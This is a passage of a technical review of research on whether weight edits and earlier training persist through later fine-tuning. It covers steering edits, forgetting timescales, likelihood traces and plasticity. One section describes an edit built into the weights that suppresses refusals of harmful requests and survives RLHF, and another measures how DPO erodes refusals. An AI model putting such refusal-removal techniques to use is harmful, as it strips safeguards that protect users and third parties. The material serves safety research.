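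$$R_k = \frac{m'_k - m_k}{m'_0 - m_0}$$

A value of 1 means the effect is as large as before, and 0 means it is gone. The control has to go through the later training too, because otherwise a change that this training would cause in any model can look like a change in the mark.

### Steering built into the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran a test of this kind on five chat models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They built a steering direction into each model's weights in a single step and then fine-tuned all the weights with ordinary training, so there was no separate release stage.

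In one experiment, the edit made answers shorter. Glass and colleagues found a direction $d$ for brevity by comparing average activations on prompts with and without an instruction to answer very briefly. They then changed the matrices $W$ that write to the activations:

$$W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$$

This multiplies the part of each matrix's output along $d$ by $1 + a$. An automatic search chose a strength for each layer to make answers short with little change to the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The edit can only amplify a signal that is already present, and all 300 test prompts asked for a brief answer. The results therefore show how strongly a model responds to that request, not how long its answers are in general.

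Each edited model then received one of two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ran for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model scores the answers, ran for about 420 steps. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF | RLHF without the edit |
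|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 95.9 |

Glass and colleagues summarise each result with a preservation ratio:

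$$P = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{ft}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{steer}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{base}}$ is the length before the edit, $L_{\text{steer}}$ the length just after it, and $L_{\text{ft}}$ the length after fine-tuning. The ratio averaged 1.03 after RLHF and 0.73 after SFT. The SFT average describes none of the models well, because the three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen3 kept 29%. For Qwen3, that is a change of about ten tokens, since its answers were short to begin with.

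The preservation ratio uses the model before fine-tuning as its reference, so it can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the training. RLHF also shortened the answers of models without the edit, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. Relative to those models, the edit changed answer length by 47.1 tokens before RLHF and 36.5 after, which gives $R = 0.77$. About a quarter of the effect was therefore lost, although the preservation ratio suggests no loss.

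Glass and colleagues don't report answer lengths for unedited models after SFT, so nobody can make the same correction there. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models gave shorter answers after SFT than just after the edit, which may mean that SFT shortens those models' answers even without the edit.

In the other experiment, the edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%, then rose to 61% after SFT but only to 7% after RLHF. Unedited models refused 94% of the time after the same SFT. Glass and colleagues point to the training data as the reason for the difference. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers are refusals, while few examples directly discourage brevity. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the share of refusals to test it.

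The comparison between SFT and RLHF is weaker still, and Glass and colleagues warn against reading it as a comparison of methods. The RLHF runs used different data, a learning rate ten times smaller, and fewer than half as many steps. Longer RLHF might have eroded the edit too. Most of the results also come from single runs. Five repeats of one RLHF condition gave similar refusal rates, from 13% to 16%, but the SFT runs, where the models differed most, had no repeats.

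### How far the weights moved

Glass and colleagues then checked whether fine-tuning had undone the edit itself. Their recovery ratio compares how strongly the matrices write along $d$ at three points:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\rVert}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means that the edited matrices write along $d$ as strongly as they did right after the edit, and 1 means that they are back to their original strength. Across all 20 runs, $\rho$ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. SOLAR's brevity disappeared completely after SFT, even though $\rho$ was at most 0.001 in every brevity run. Recovery of behaviour did not correlate significantly with recovery of the weights.

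A low $\rho$ would be unremarkable if fine-tuning hardly moves the weights in any direction. The appendix of the same paper contains the necessary control. Let $U$ be the total change that fine-tuning made to the edited matrices. For any unit direction $v$,

$$u(v) = \frac{\lVert v^\top U\rVert}{\lVert v^\top W_{\text{orig}}\rVert}$$

gives the size of the change along $v$ relative to what was there originally. It averaged 1.21% along the steering directions and 0.55% along 1,000 random ones.

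So the weights moved very little in any direction. If an edit removes a direction completely, $d^\top W_{\text{steer}}$ is zero and $\rho$ is exactly $u(d)$. An update of one or two per cent could then restore only one or two per cent of the original strength, even if all of it went toward restoring that direction. The edit survives in the weights mostly because fine-tuning updates are small, so its survival is not evidence that steering edits are especially durable.

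The control also shows that fine-tuning changed the weights more along the steering direction than along a random one. The ratio between the two changes within each run averaged 2.9. Most of the change along the steering direction didn't restore the old weights. For edits that removed a direction completely, the cosine similarity between the change along $d$ and the original weights along $d$ averaged 0.071. For two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries, its magnitude is typically about 0.016, so the update may have slightly restored the old pattern. Measured more directly, the update cancelled at most 0.79% of the whole edit.

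Glass and colleagues think the models recovered their behaviour through other pathways, as the network does in the linear model of ablation. But they did not trace any such pathway, and they measured only the attention-output and feed-forward matrices that contained the edit.

Subtracting the brevity edit from SOLAR after SFT would help show how SFT affected it. If SFT cancelled the edit by learning an opposite change, subtracting the edit should make the answers longer than those of an unedited model given the same SFT. If later layers instead stopped responding to the edit's direction, subtracting it should change little.

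Edits that insert facts can be less durable. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning damaged a much larger fraction of these edits than LoRA did, and that the choice of training data also mattered. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that the damage depends on both the editing method and the later task.

AlphaEdit, an editing method, stores new facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* suggests that fine-tuning can easily overwrite these facts because it can change those directions without raising its loss. So a flat direction has no gradient to either remove a mark or protect it.

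### Fast suppression and slow drift

Behaviour and internal representations may also change at different speeds for a more general reason. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each sentence has 16 tokens and a hidden tree structure four levels deep. At every level, a symbol can expand into several interchangeable pairs of symbols at the level below, much as one meaning can have several wordings. In the main experiment, the models first learned six expansions for each symbol and then trained on text that used only three of them.

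The deleted expansions' share of the generated text soon fell from about half to nearly zero, but the models could still interpret them. When Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one that had the same meaning, the activations hardly changed. The models also still predicted the next token accurately after a context full of deleted expansions. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

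Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how Adam moves the weights. Each Adam step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs vary at random, it travels only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $\delta$ is therefore

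$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{\delta}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{\delta}{\eta}\right)^2$$

If a steady gradient suppresses the behaviour and accumulated noise erodes the representation, then with a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression should take 10 times as long and erosion 100 times as long. The results at three learning rates closely matched both predictions.

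In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested the noise explanation directly by changing the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens to which the model already assigned very low probability. The use of deleted expansions then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure against the deleted expansions therefore did not cause the decay.

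Regularisation changed the slow process but did not delay the fast one. Weight decay made the representations disappear sooner when it was strong enough to act before the noise did. It takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have an effect, where $\lambda$ is its strength, so here too it matters little in most fine-tuning runs. Regularising towards the pretrained weights made the representations last longer and, when strong enough, preserved them for the whole run.

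The same order of events appeared in a 34-million-parameter model that had learned English and French together and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to lose the difference between coherent and scrambled text only after about step 100. A model trained on English and Turkish behaved similarly. In two larger code models, Luo and colleagues found this separation between the two changes only in limited cases.

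The gap in the bilingual model was fairly short, but the model was trained at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, which is high for fine-tuning. If the square law also holds for this model, which Luo and colleagues did not test, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ would delay the loss of French representations from about step 100 to about step 3,600. Many fine-tuning runs end before that, and an internal mark may survive such a run only because the slow process has not had time to erase it.

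### Likelihood traces of earlier data

A model can also return to its old score on a behavioural test while still assigning higher probability to text from its earlier training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B on one kind of text and then on its opposite: positive film reviews and then negative ones, safe answers and then unsafe ones, or harmful advice and then correct advice.

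During the second stage, the researchers looked for the checkpoint where the model's score had returned to its starting value. For safety and sentiment, the score had to be within half a percentage point of that value. For misalignment, where the test had only 44 prompts, they allowed a difference of three percentage points.

At these matched checkpoints, Huang and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token on the first-stage data was higher than in the starting model in every case. The table shows the increase for the shortest and longest first stages, averaged here over their three seeds.

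| First-stage data | Increase after 128 steps | Increase after 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 0.108 | 0.127 |
| Negative reviews | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Safe answers | 0.232 | 0.336 |
| Harmful advice | 0.162 | 0.183 |

An increase of 0.336 makes each token about 40% more probable on average, so the matched models had clearly not returned to where they started. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from the first stage, because the reference model had no second stage. Training on negative reviews should also make positive reviews more likely, since both are film reviews. Models with the shortest first stage already showed 69% to 89% of the increase, as expected if the second stage had supplied much of it.

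The further rise with a longer first stage is better evidence of a trace, but it isn't conclusive either. Huang and colleagues chose a separate stopping point for each model, so models with a longer first stage may also have had a longer second one. A control trained only on the second stage, for the same number of steps, would settle both questions.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did have a matched control. The Allen Institute for AI had released a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B, along with the data order for the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.2% of the text segments with documents of their own. They had paired similar documents in advance and inserted one from each of the 7,814 pairs, chosen at random.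 The released model served as the control.

When a document was new to the model, including it once in training raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token compared with a model trained without it. Both models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. At the checkpoint corresponding to the released chat model, 89% of the average effect remained.

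The pairs were essential for separating two effects. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more likely, by 0.0421 per token, because the altered model had been trained on similar ones. The effect of inserting a particular paper was only 0.0232 per token. Comparing the two models on the inserted papers alone would have mixed these effects, and Huang and colleagues' design could have the same problem.

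Traces of a document can also fade quickly. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. They appeared when the learning rate was high, which should make the initial effect larger, and most of the stage's training was still to come. By the final checkpoint, the time of insertion made little difference. The 89% figure therefore applies to one particular course of later training and is not a general survival rate. Banaei and colleagues also changed the data rather than a component, and a change to a component might fade at a different rate.

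*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) connects likelihood traces with behaviour more directly. Models learned one fact and then ten more, either from a repeated statement or from varied examples. When a model could no longer answer questions about the first fact, a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's likelihood remained.

Whether the model could still answer depended mainly on the later training. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference (estimated effect −2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1).

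### Reversed task order

In these studies, something inside the model persists after its behaviour changes. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Mutlu instead starts with two networks that have come to behave alike and follows their representations through much longer shared training. The history score is one minus the average CKA over two hidden layers.

The scores of 0.139 at matched accuracy and 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates come from separate tests, so they don't form a trend. For the five pairs in the longer test, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), but there was no sign of a fall.

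Learning 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 changes which answers are correct as well as which images appear. Mutlu therefore ran a further control in which both phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs reached matched accuracy, with an average history score of 0.162, so the difference doesn't depend on splitting the digits into two groups.

The experiment still lacks a baseline comparison between two networks trained with the same task order but differently shuffled early data. If those networks ended 0.12 apart, most of the 0.139 gap would be ordinary variation, whereas a distance of 0.02 would mean that most of it came from the task order.

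The baseline matters even more after 50,000 updates, because two networks can drift apart during shared training. In Mutlu's comparison of activation functions at a slightly lower learning rate, networks with ordinary rectified linear units and networks with a "leaky" version, which lets a small negative signal through, had almost the same history score after 10,000 updates (0.130 and 0.131). By 50,000 updates, the score had risen to 0.155 for the ordinary units and fallen to 0.115 for the leaky ones. This is weak evidence, from only five pairs, but it suggests that the later scores depend partly on what happens during shared training. A score that stays high for 50,000 updates may therefore combine a preserved difference with a new one.

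We also can't estimate from this experiment how large or durable such a difference would be in a fine-tuned language model. The network had about 420,000 weights, started from random values, and learned an easy task. It trained without weight decay, which would have gradually reduced some kinds of difference.

### A longer path in preference training

Pollanen's test of hysteresis (an effect that persists after its cause has gone) is closer to ordinary practice because it used DPO on Mistral-7B. But the training path with early exposure to a higher β was also twice as long, so its worse result on logic questions could come from the extra training, the higher β or both.

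Pollanen's other runs give a rough idea of which is more likely. In a sweep with one seed, Pollanen trained the model for 200 steps from the same starting point at each value of β. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Logic | Output format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps at 0.01 (one seed) | +0.04 | −0.90 |
| 200 steps at 0.02 (one seed) | −0.02 | −1.17 |
| 200 steps at 0.01 (five seeds) | +0.29 | −0.76 |
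| 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 (five seeds) | −0.12 | −1.02 |

For logic, doubling β made a difference of only 0.06 in the sweep, much less than the gap of 0.41 between the two paths, which suggests that the gap comes from the length of training. For output format, the two differences are almost the same, at 0.27 and 0.26, which is consistent with a lasting effect of the higher β. One seed is too few to rely on in either case, especially as Pollanen found that outcomes near these values of β vary a lot between seeds.

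The logic result is also imprecise. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.76 for the gap, and the score is an average over only three questions. Pollanen measured only answer probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the models differed internally in any particular way. Sweeney's work on training order includes a DPO test with matched batches, so comparisons with equal amounts of training are feasible.

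### Reading the result

If behaviour and internals both still differ from the control by more than the noise floor, the mark has survived that type and amount of training. The experimenter should then check whether the later training could have removed it. In Glass and colleagues' RLHF runs, the edited matrices changed by only about 0.7% along the steering direction, so those runs were a weak test of whether the edit would last. Continuing on data that rewards the opposite behaviour is a stronger test. Measuring at widely spaced points, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, also helps, because a single measurement can't distinguish a stable mark from a slowly fading one.

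When only the behaviour returns to the control's level, the model may have compensated for a change that still has an effect, it may have stopped using the changed part, or its weights may have moved too little to erase anything. A random-direction control like Glass and colleagues' checks the third possibility. Reversing the original change in the altered model, and making the same adjustment to the control, helps distinguish the first two. A remaining internal difference may also affect how quickly the model learns something new.

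When two models' internals appear to converge but their behaviour still differs, the internal measure has usually missed a difference. If the final activations do match, the output weights must differ. Chen and colleagues' briefly penalised BERT models may be an example. Their CKA similarity had returned towards the level of ordinary models, but their word predictions still seemed to differ. CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, so the next step is to compare activations along the direction the experimenter changed, and then to swap the two models' output layers.

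## Testing whether the past changes how the model learns next

Two models can have the same test scores and still change by different amounts when someone trains them on the same batch. For one small step of plain gradient descent, the outputs on a set of test inputs change by about

$$\Delta f_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\,J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{batch}}^\top\,g$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's outputs on the training batch. The two $J$ matrices, called Jacobians, record how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the test inputs and on the batch. Models with identical outputs have the same $g$, but their Jacobians can differ, as they do in Hofmann and Mäder's rescaled networks. The test inputs can come from the new task or an old one, so the formula covers forgetting as well as learning.

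Models with equal scores can still produce different outputs. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and a prompt counts as refused whenever refusing is the most likely answer. In one model, the margin in favour of refusing is normally distributed across prompts with an average of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 1. In the other, the average is 2.56 and the standard deviation is 2. If training lowers every margin by 1 in both models, the first now refuses 61% of the prompts and the second 78%. This gap comes entirely from differences in the margins that existed before training, which measuring the margins beforehand would have revealed.

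### How to run the comparison

1. Match the models on measures chosen in advance, including continuous ones such as the loss or the probability of refusing, and check the match with an equivalence test.
2. Give both models a fresh optimiser, so that running averages from earlier training can't cause the effect.
3. Train both on identical batches and test them often, for example after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, because a slower learner may catch up by the end.
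4. Compare how much each model gained on the new task from its own starting point, how much it lost on old tasks, and in which directions its activations moved.
5. Repeat the comparison with two models that share a history, to measure ordinary variation.

Four studies from 2026 follow parts of this procedure: Lu and colleagues' work on the end of pretraining; Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*; Feng, Ghosal and colleagues' *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*; and Deng, Liu and colleagues' *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*. They altered data, rewards or the order of tasks, rather than changing a component early and then releasing it. They can therefore show that training history affects later learning, but not that a brief freeze or ablation would have the same effect.

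| Study | What differed earlier | Models | Match at the start of the shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Last 500 million tokens of pretraining | OLMo 2 and Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Web and safety copies of OLMo 2 within about a point on refusals, instruction following and general ability |
| Schulz | Whether rewards depended on the model's answers | Qwen3, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Often a few points apart |
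| Feng and colleagues | Whether pretraining included some post-training data | 135 million and 1 billion parameters | Nearly equal loss on the post-training data in the main test |
| Deng and colleagues | The second of several image tasks | Four image models, the largest with about 60 million parameters | Not matched, because the networks had learned different classes |

### The last stretch of pretraining

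Lu and colleagues took an OLMo 2 checkpoint at 49 billion tokens and trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of their total pretraining. Each copy used safety text, web text, filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or prose about how AI systems should behave. A seventh copy skipped the extra pretraining. After the same preference optimisation (DPO), the copy trained on safety text lost fewer refusals than the copy trained on web text. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

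| Last 500 million tokens | Refusals after supervised fine-tuning | Lost during DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 37.8 points | 49.8% |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 points | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 points | 64.2% |

Among the other copies, only the one trained on synthetic educational text ended with a refusal rate close to the safety copy's. The prose about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so learning refusal phrases probably does not explain the safety copy's result.

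DPO removed fewer refusals when the model was trained on the safety text last. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. After DPO, refusals fell by an average of 21 points across three tests when the safety text came second, and by 36 points when it came first.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The web and safety copies both reached about 59% accuracy at finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and their learning curves overlapped. But the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, while the safety copy's fell by 6.1. After training on a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. During DPO, the weights of both copies changed by the same relative amount, about 0.17%, in the one seed that the researchers checked, so the safety copy didn't keep more of its refusals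 simply by changing less.

The copies were well matched after supervised fine-tuning, but less closely than it first appears. The safety copy refused slightly less often than the web copy, so a head start in refusals can't explain its advantage. But with only three seeds, a p-value of 0.069 for that difference is weak evidence that the two were equal. A test across all six copies with extra pretraining gave an F statistic of 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04), so some of them probably differed. The models also scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so equal scores there provide no information about their knowledge.

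The more serious gap is that, as in the refusal margin example, the safety copy could have started with larger margins and the same refusal rate, because Lu and colleagues counted refusals only in each model's single most likely answer. Projecting the activations onto a refusal direction didn't cleanly separate the copies, which is some evidence against this. Comparing the copies' probabilities of refusing before DPO would test it directly.

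It is also unclear whether the effect would matter in a fully trained model. The safety copy's advantage fell from 9.1 points when the copies split at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and 0.5 at 4 trillion, though the 3.0-point result varied too much between seeds to distinguish it from zero. In Pythia, a different model family, the effect went in the same direction at 50 billion tokens. The web-text copy lost 25.3 points and the safety copy lost 10.5, but these copies were less closely matched because they had started 4.7 points apart.

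### Rewards that follow the model's answers

Schulz borrowed a design from experiments on learned helplessness, in which two animals receive the same shocks but only one can end them. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a two-turn text game, answering A or B on each turn. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with new answer tokens.

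Schulz cleared the prompt and the optimiser state, so only the weights carried over to the new game. Schulz also rescaled the weights around each trained unit to a standard size without changing what the network computes. This removed the kind of imbalance that Hofmann and Mäder created, so such an imbalance can't cause any difference in learning.

The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the measurements during training, their expected reward rose by 4.02 points more than their twins' (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The advantage was 3.02 points across eight separately trained starting models and 3.90 points in four runs with Qwen3-1.7B. After 16 updates, the twins performed almost equally well, so a test at the end would have shown almost no difference.

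Copies trained with uninformative rewards later learned about as fast as reference copies that had no reward learning, while copies trained with informative rewards gained 3.81 points more. The difference therefore arose mostly because informative rewards helped later learning, not because uninformative rewards harmed it.

But the twins had also answered differently during the first game. In the first eight pairs, the copies with informative rewards produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and their twins in 634. When Schulz trained further copies to imitate the first group's answers without rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the reference. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from repeating one consistent answer.

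A second experiment removed this difference. Both twins in each of 16 pairs trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. In one twin the rewards always followed the same sequence, and in the other they fell on random rounds. The first twin's probability of giving the correct answer in a new three-step task rose by 8.67 points more than the second's (interval 7.71 to 9.45).

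A difference in current ability could explain part of the second experiment's results, because the faster copies started 2.92 points ahead. Subtracting each copy's starting score doesn't fully correct for this, since the starting score can also affect how fast a copy improves. If a probability $p$ rises along an S-shaped curve at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, a copy that starts at 7% initially improves 1.7 times as fast as one that starts at 4%.

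The first experiment answers this objection much better. For two of the four target sequences, the copies with informative rewards started 2.36 and 0.88 points behind but were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead after four updates. Schulz also built a linear approximation of each copy from its starting outputs and Jacobian, and used it to forecast the new training before running it. The predicted advantage was 3.08 to 5.39 points, depending on the target, and the observed advantage was 3.27 to 5.39. When both copies kept their own starting outputs but shared one Jacobian, the predicted advantage almost vanished (−1.44 to 0.38 points), and swapping their Jacobians reversed it.

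The first experiment is good evidence that training history changed how the model learned, beyond any difference in its current answers, but it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the repeated answers. The second isolates the rewards but can't rule out the effect of a head start. It also doesn't show whether the rewards themselves matter, since random rewards push a model in inconsistent directions and any other inconsistent training might have the same effect. Both experiments used simple games and trained only part of the last four layers.

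### Introducing the data early

Feng and colleagues varied when they first trained a model on a skill that later training might erase. In the main test, they pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then trained them on music-related text until the loss stopped improving. They then fine-tuned the models on 200 million tokens of chemistry text. For some models, they had already mixed part or all of the music text into pretraining.

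Just before the chemistry training, the models had almost the same loss on music text, regardless of how much early exposure they had received. After the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had consistently lower loss on music. Loss on held-out text is a finer measure than a refusal rate, so the similarity before training is more convincing here than matching yes-or-no scores would be, although models with the same average loss can still differ on individual examples.

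The models with early exposure had also trained on more music text in total, so a second test fixed the total at one pass through the music data and varied how much of it came during pretraining. The models with more early exposure were worse at music before the chemistry training but better after it, which a head start can't explain. The two tests complement each other because the first roughly equalises starting performance and the second equalises the amount of data.

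Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between giving all the music data early and giving it all late. They also say that retention improved consistently as the early share grew, so the case for an intermediate split may depend on also valuing performance before the chemistry training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that introducing the target data early reduced forgetting of general web text, as did mixing some of that web text into later training.

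At 1 billion parameters, early exposure again improved the trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one, both with music text and with Tulu 3, a modern mixture of instructions. It made no noticeable difference to that trade-off with FLAN, an older instruction dataset.

Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network in which, as in the two-weight model, neither of a feature's weights can grow if both are zero. General text never activates the features specific to music, so a model pretrained only on general text has to learn music by changing features that other tasks share. Chemistry training then overwrites those changes. Mixing in a little music early lets the music-specific features start to grow, and chemistry training doesn't change them because chemistry text doesn't activate them.

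Real models meet these conditions only approximately. Their weights are rarely exactly zero, so enough later training might develop the same features, and chemistry text probably has some effect on them.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining they couldn't change. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on chemistry text and measured how much it forgot of its instruction data. Among examples with the same loss just before the chemistry training, forgetting was about a quarter as large for those the original pretrained model had already predicted well as for the rest. This is weak evidence that early familiarity protects against forgetting. If two examples have equal loss after instruction tuning, the one that started with the higher loss must have improved more. Its loss would therefore rise more if the chemistry training partly reversed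 the instruction tuning, even if early familiarity gave no protection.

### Directions that later learning reuses

In one experiment, Deng and colleagues compared how representations moved in two copies of a pretrained image network. Both copies first learned to recognise deer and frogs. One then learned trucks and ships, while the other learned horses and aeroplanes. After that, both trained on identical images, first of birds and cars and then of cats and dogs, with some images from earlier shared tasks mixed in.

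For each copy, the researchers found the main directions in which the activations for deer and frogs had moved during the second task. They then measured how much of the later movement lay along those directions:

$$C = \frac{\lVert DU\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $D$ holds the movement of each image's activations minus the average movement, and the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions. There were usually 8 directions, in a space of 192 to 1,024 dimensions.

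In all 16 comparisons on the first shared task, each copy moved more along its own early directions than along the other copy's. The comparisons covered four kinds of network and two image datasets. The difference ranged from 1.8 to 16.0 percentage points. In the largest case, 38.4% of a copy's later movement lay along its own early directions and 22.4% along the other copy's.

The preference weakened with further training. On the dataset with two shared tasks, the average advantage fell from 4.6 points during the first task to 1.8 during the second, and it fell in all eight comparisons. The optimiser was reset at the start of each task, so running averages carried over from earlier tasks can't explain the preference.

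Current ability might explain some of the effect. The copies had learned different classes before the shared training began, and a network that can already recognise trucks may use some of the same features for cars. Forgetting might also explain some of it, because the shared training included no images from the second task and may have been undoing what each copy had learned from that task. The measure squares the movement, so it counts backward and forward movement along a direction equally. Comparing the signs of the early and later movements would show whether the later training continued the earlier changes or reversed them.

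Deng and colleagues also tested whether such directions matter for learning. They pooled the early directions from several training runs and penalised movement along them while other networks learned their final task. Accuracy on that task, averaged over five epochs, was 6.5 to 21.6 points lower than with a penalty on random directions that removed a similar amount of movement. When the two penalties had the same strength, the gap was 0.4 to 8.3 points, and it was clearly different from zero in five of eight cases. The effects on old tasks were mixed.

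This penalty is the closest the four studies come to an internal intervention. But like most of the interventions described earlier, it stayed on throughout, so it doesn't test whether an early change would last. The pattern may also depend on the training method. When the researchers stopped mixing in old images, two of the four networks still clearly favoured the early directions throughout, while results for the other two were inconsistent.

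### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

More pretraining usually improves a model, but it can also make the model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

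These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later one had also trained at a lower rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, each with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. Models pretrained for longer had a larger increase in loss on general text after a fixed amount of random noise was added to their weights, or after fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model removed this effect on some tasks but not others. A low enough rate could limit the increase in loss, but sometimes the model then learned less from fine-tuning.

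The main challenge comes from Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), who argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate in pretraining causes the harm, rather than the number of tokens alone. They reason that training is stable only where curvature is below $2/\eta$, so as the learning rate $\eta$ falls, training can settle in more sharply curved regions, where a fine-tuning step of a given size changes the model's representations more.

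The timing in SmolLM3-3B supports this. Its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only near the end. Sharpness and the amount that fine-tuning changed the representations stayed roughly level until the rate began to fall. Both then rose steeply, and forgetting jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove the cause. Developers also often change the data mixture in this final phase, which could contribute.

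The two groups agree more than their main claims suggest. Rofin and colleagues estimate sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions change, which is close to Springer and colleagues' test of sensitivity. They disagree about what makes a model sensitive. Results from the small models seem to support the number of tokens as the cause, since every run ended at a learning rate of zero. But if the batch size was the same, a run on 128 billion tokens also spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as a run on 4 billion, so this comparison doesn't separate the two causes either.

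Changing the learning rate schedule directly gives stronger evidence that it matters. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and kept the learning rate constant after warm-up. Before fine-tuning, these models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned separately for each model, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them. The ranking also reversed in a longer test with 2 trillion tokens. The gains are small, and the experiment compares schedules rather than lengths of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the schedule accounts for all of the overtraining effect.

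In a branched experiment, checkpoints from different points in pretraining are not interchangeable starting points, even if their scores are similar. A later checkpoint may respond more strongly to the same intervention because the learning rate had already fallen by then. How training moves from one stage to the next also matters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtraining did less damage when the pretraining loss changed gradually to the instruction-tuning loss than when it switched abruptly. Mixing pretraining examples into fine-tuning throughout also reduced the damage.

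## Separating marks in the weights from marks in the optimiser

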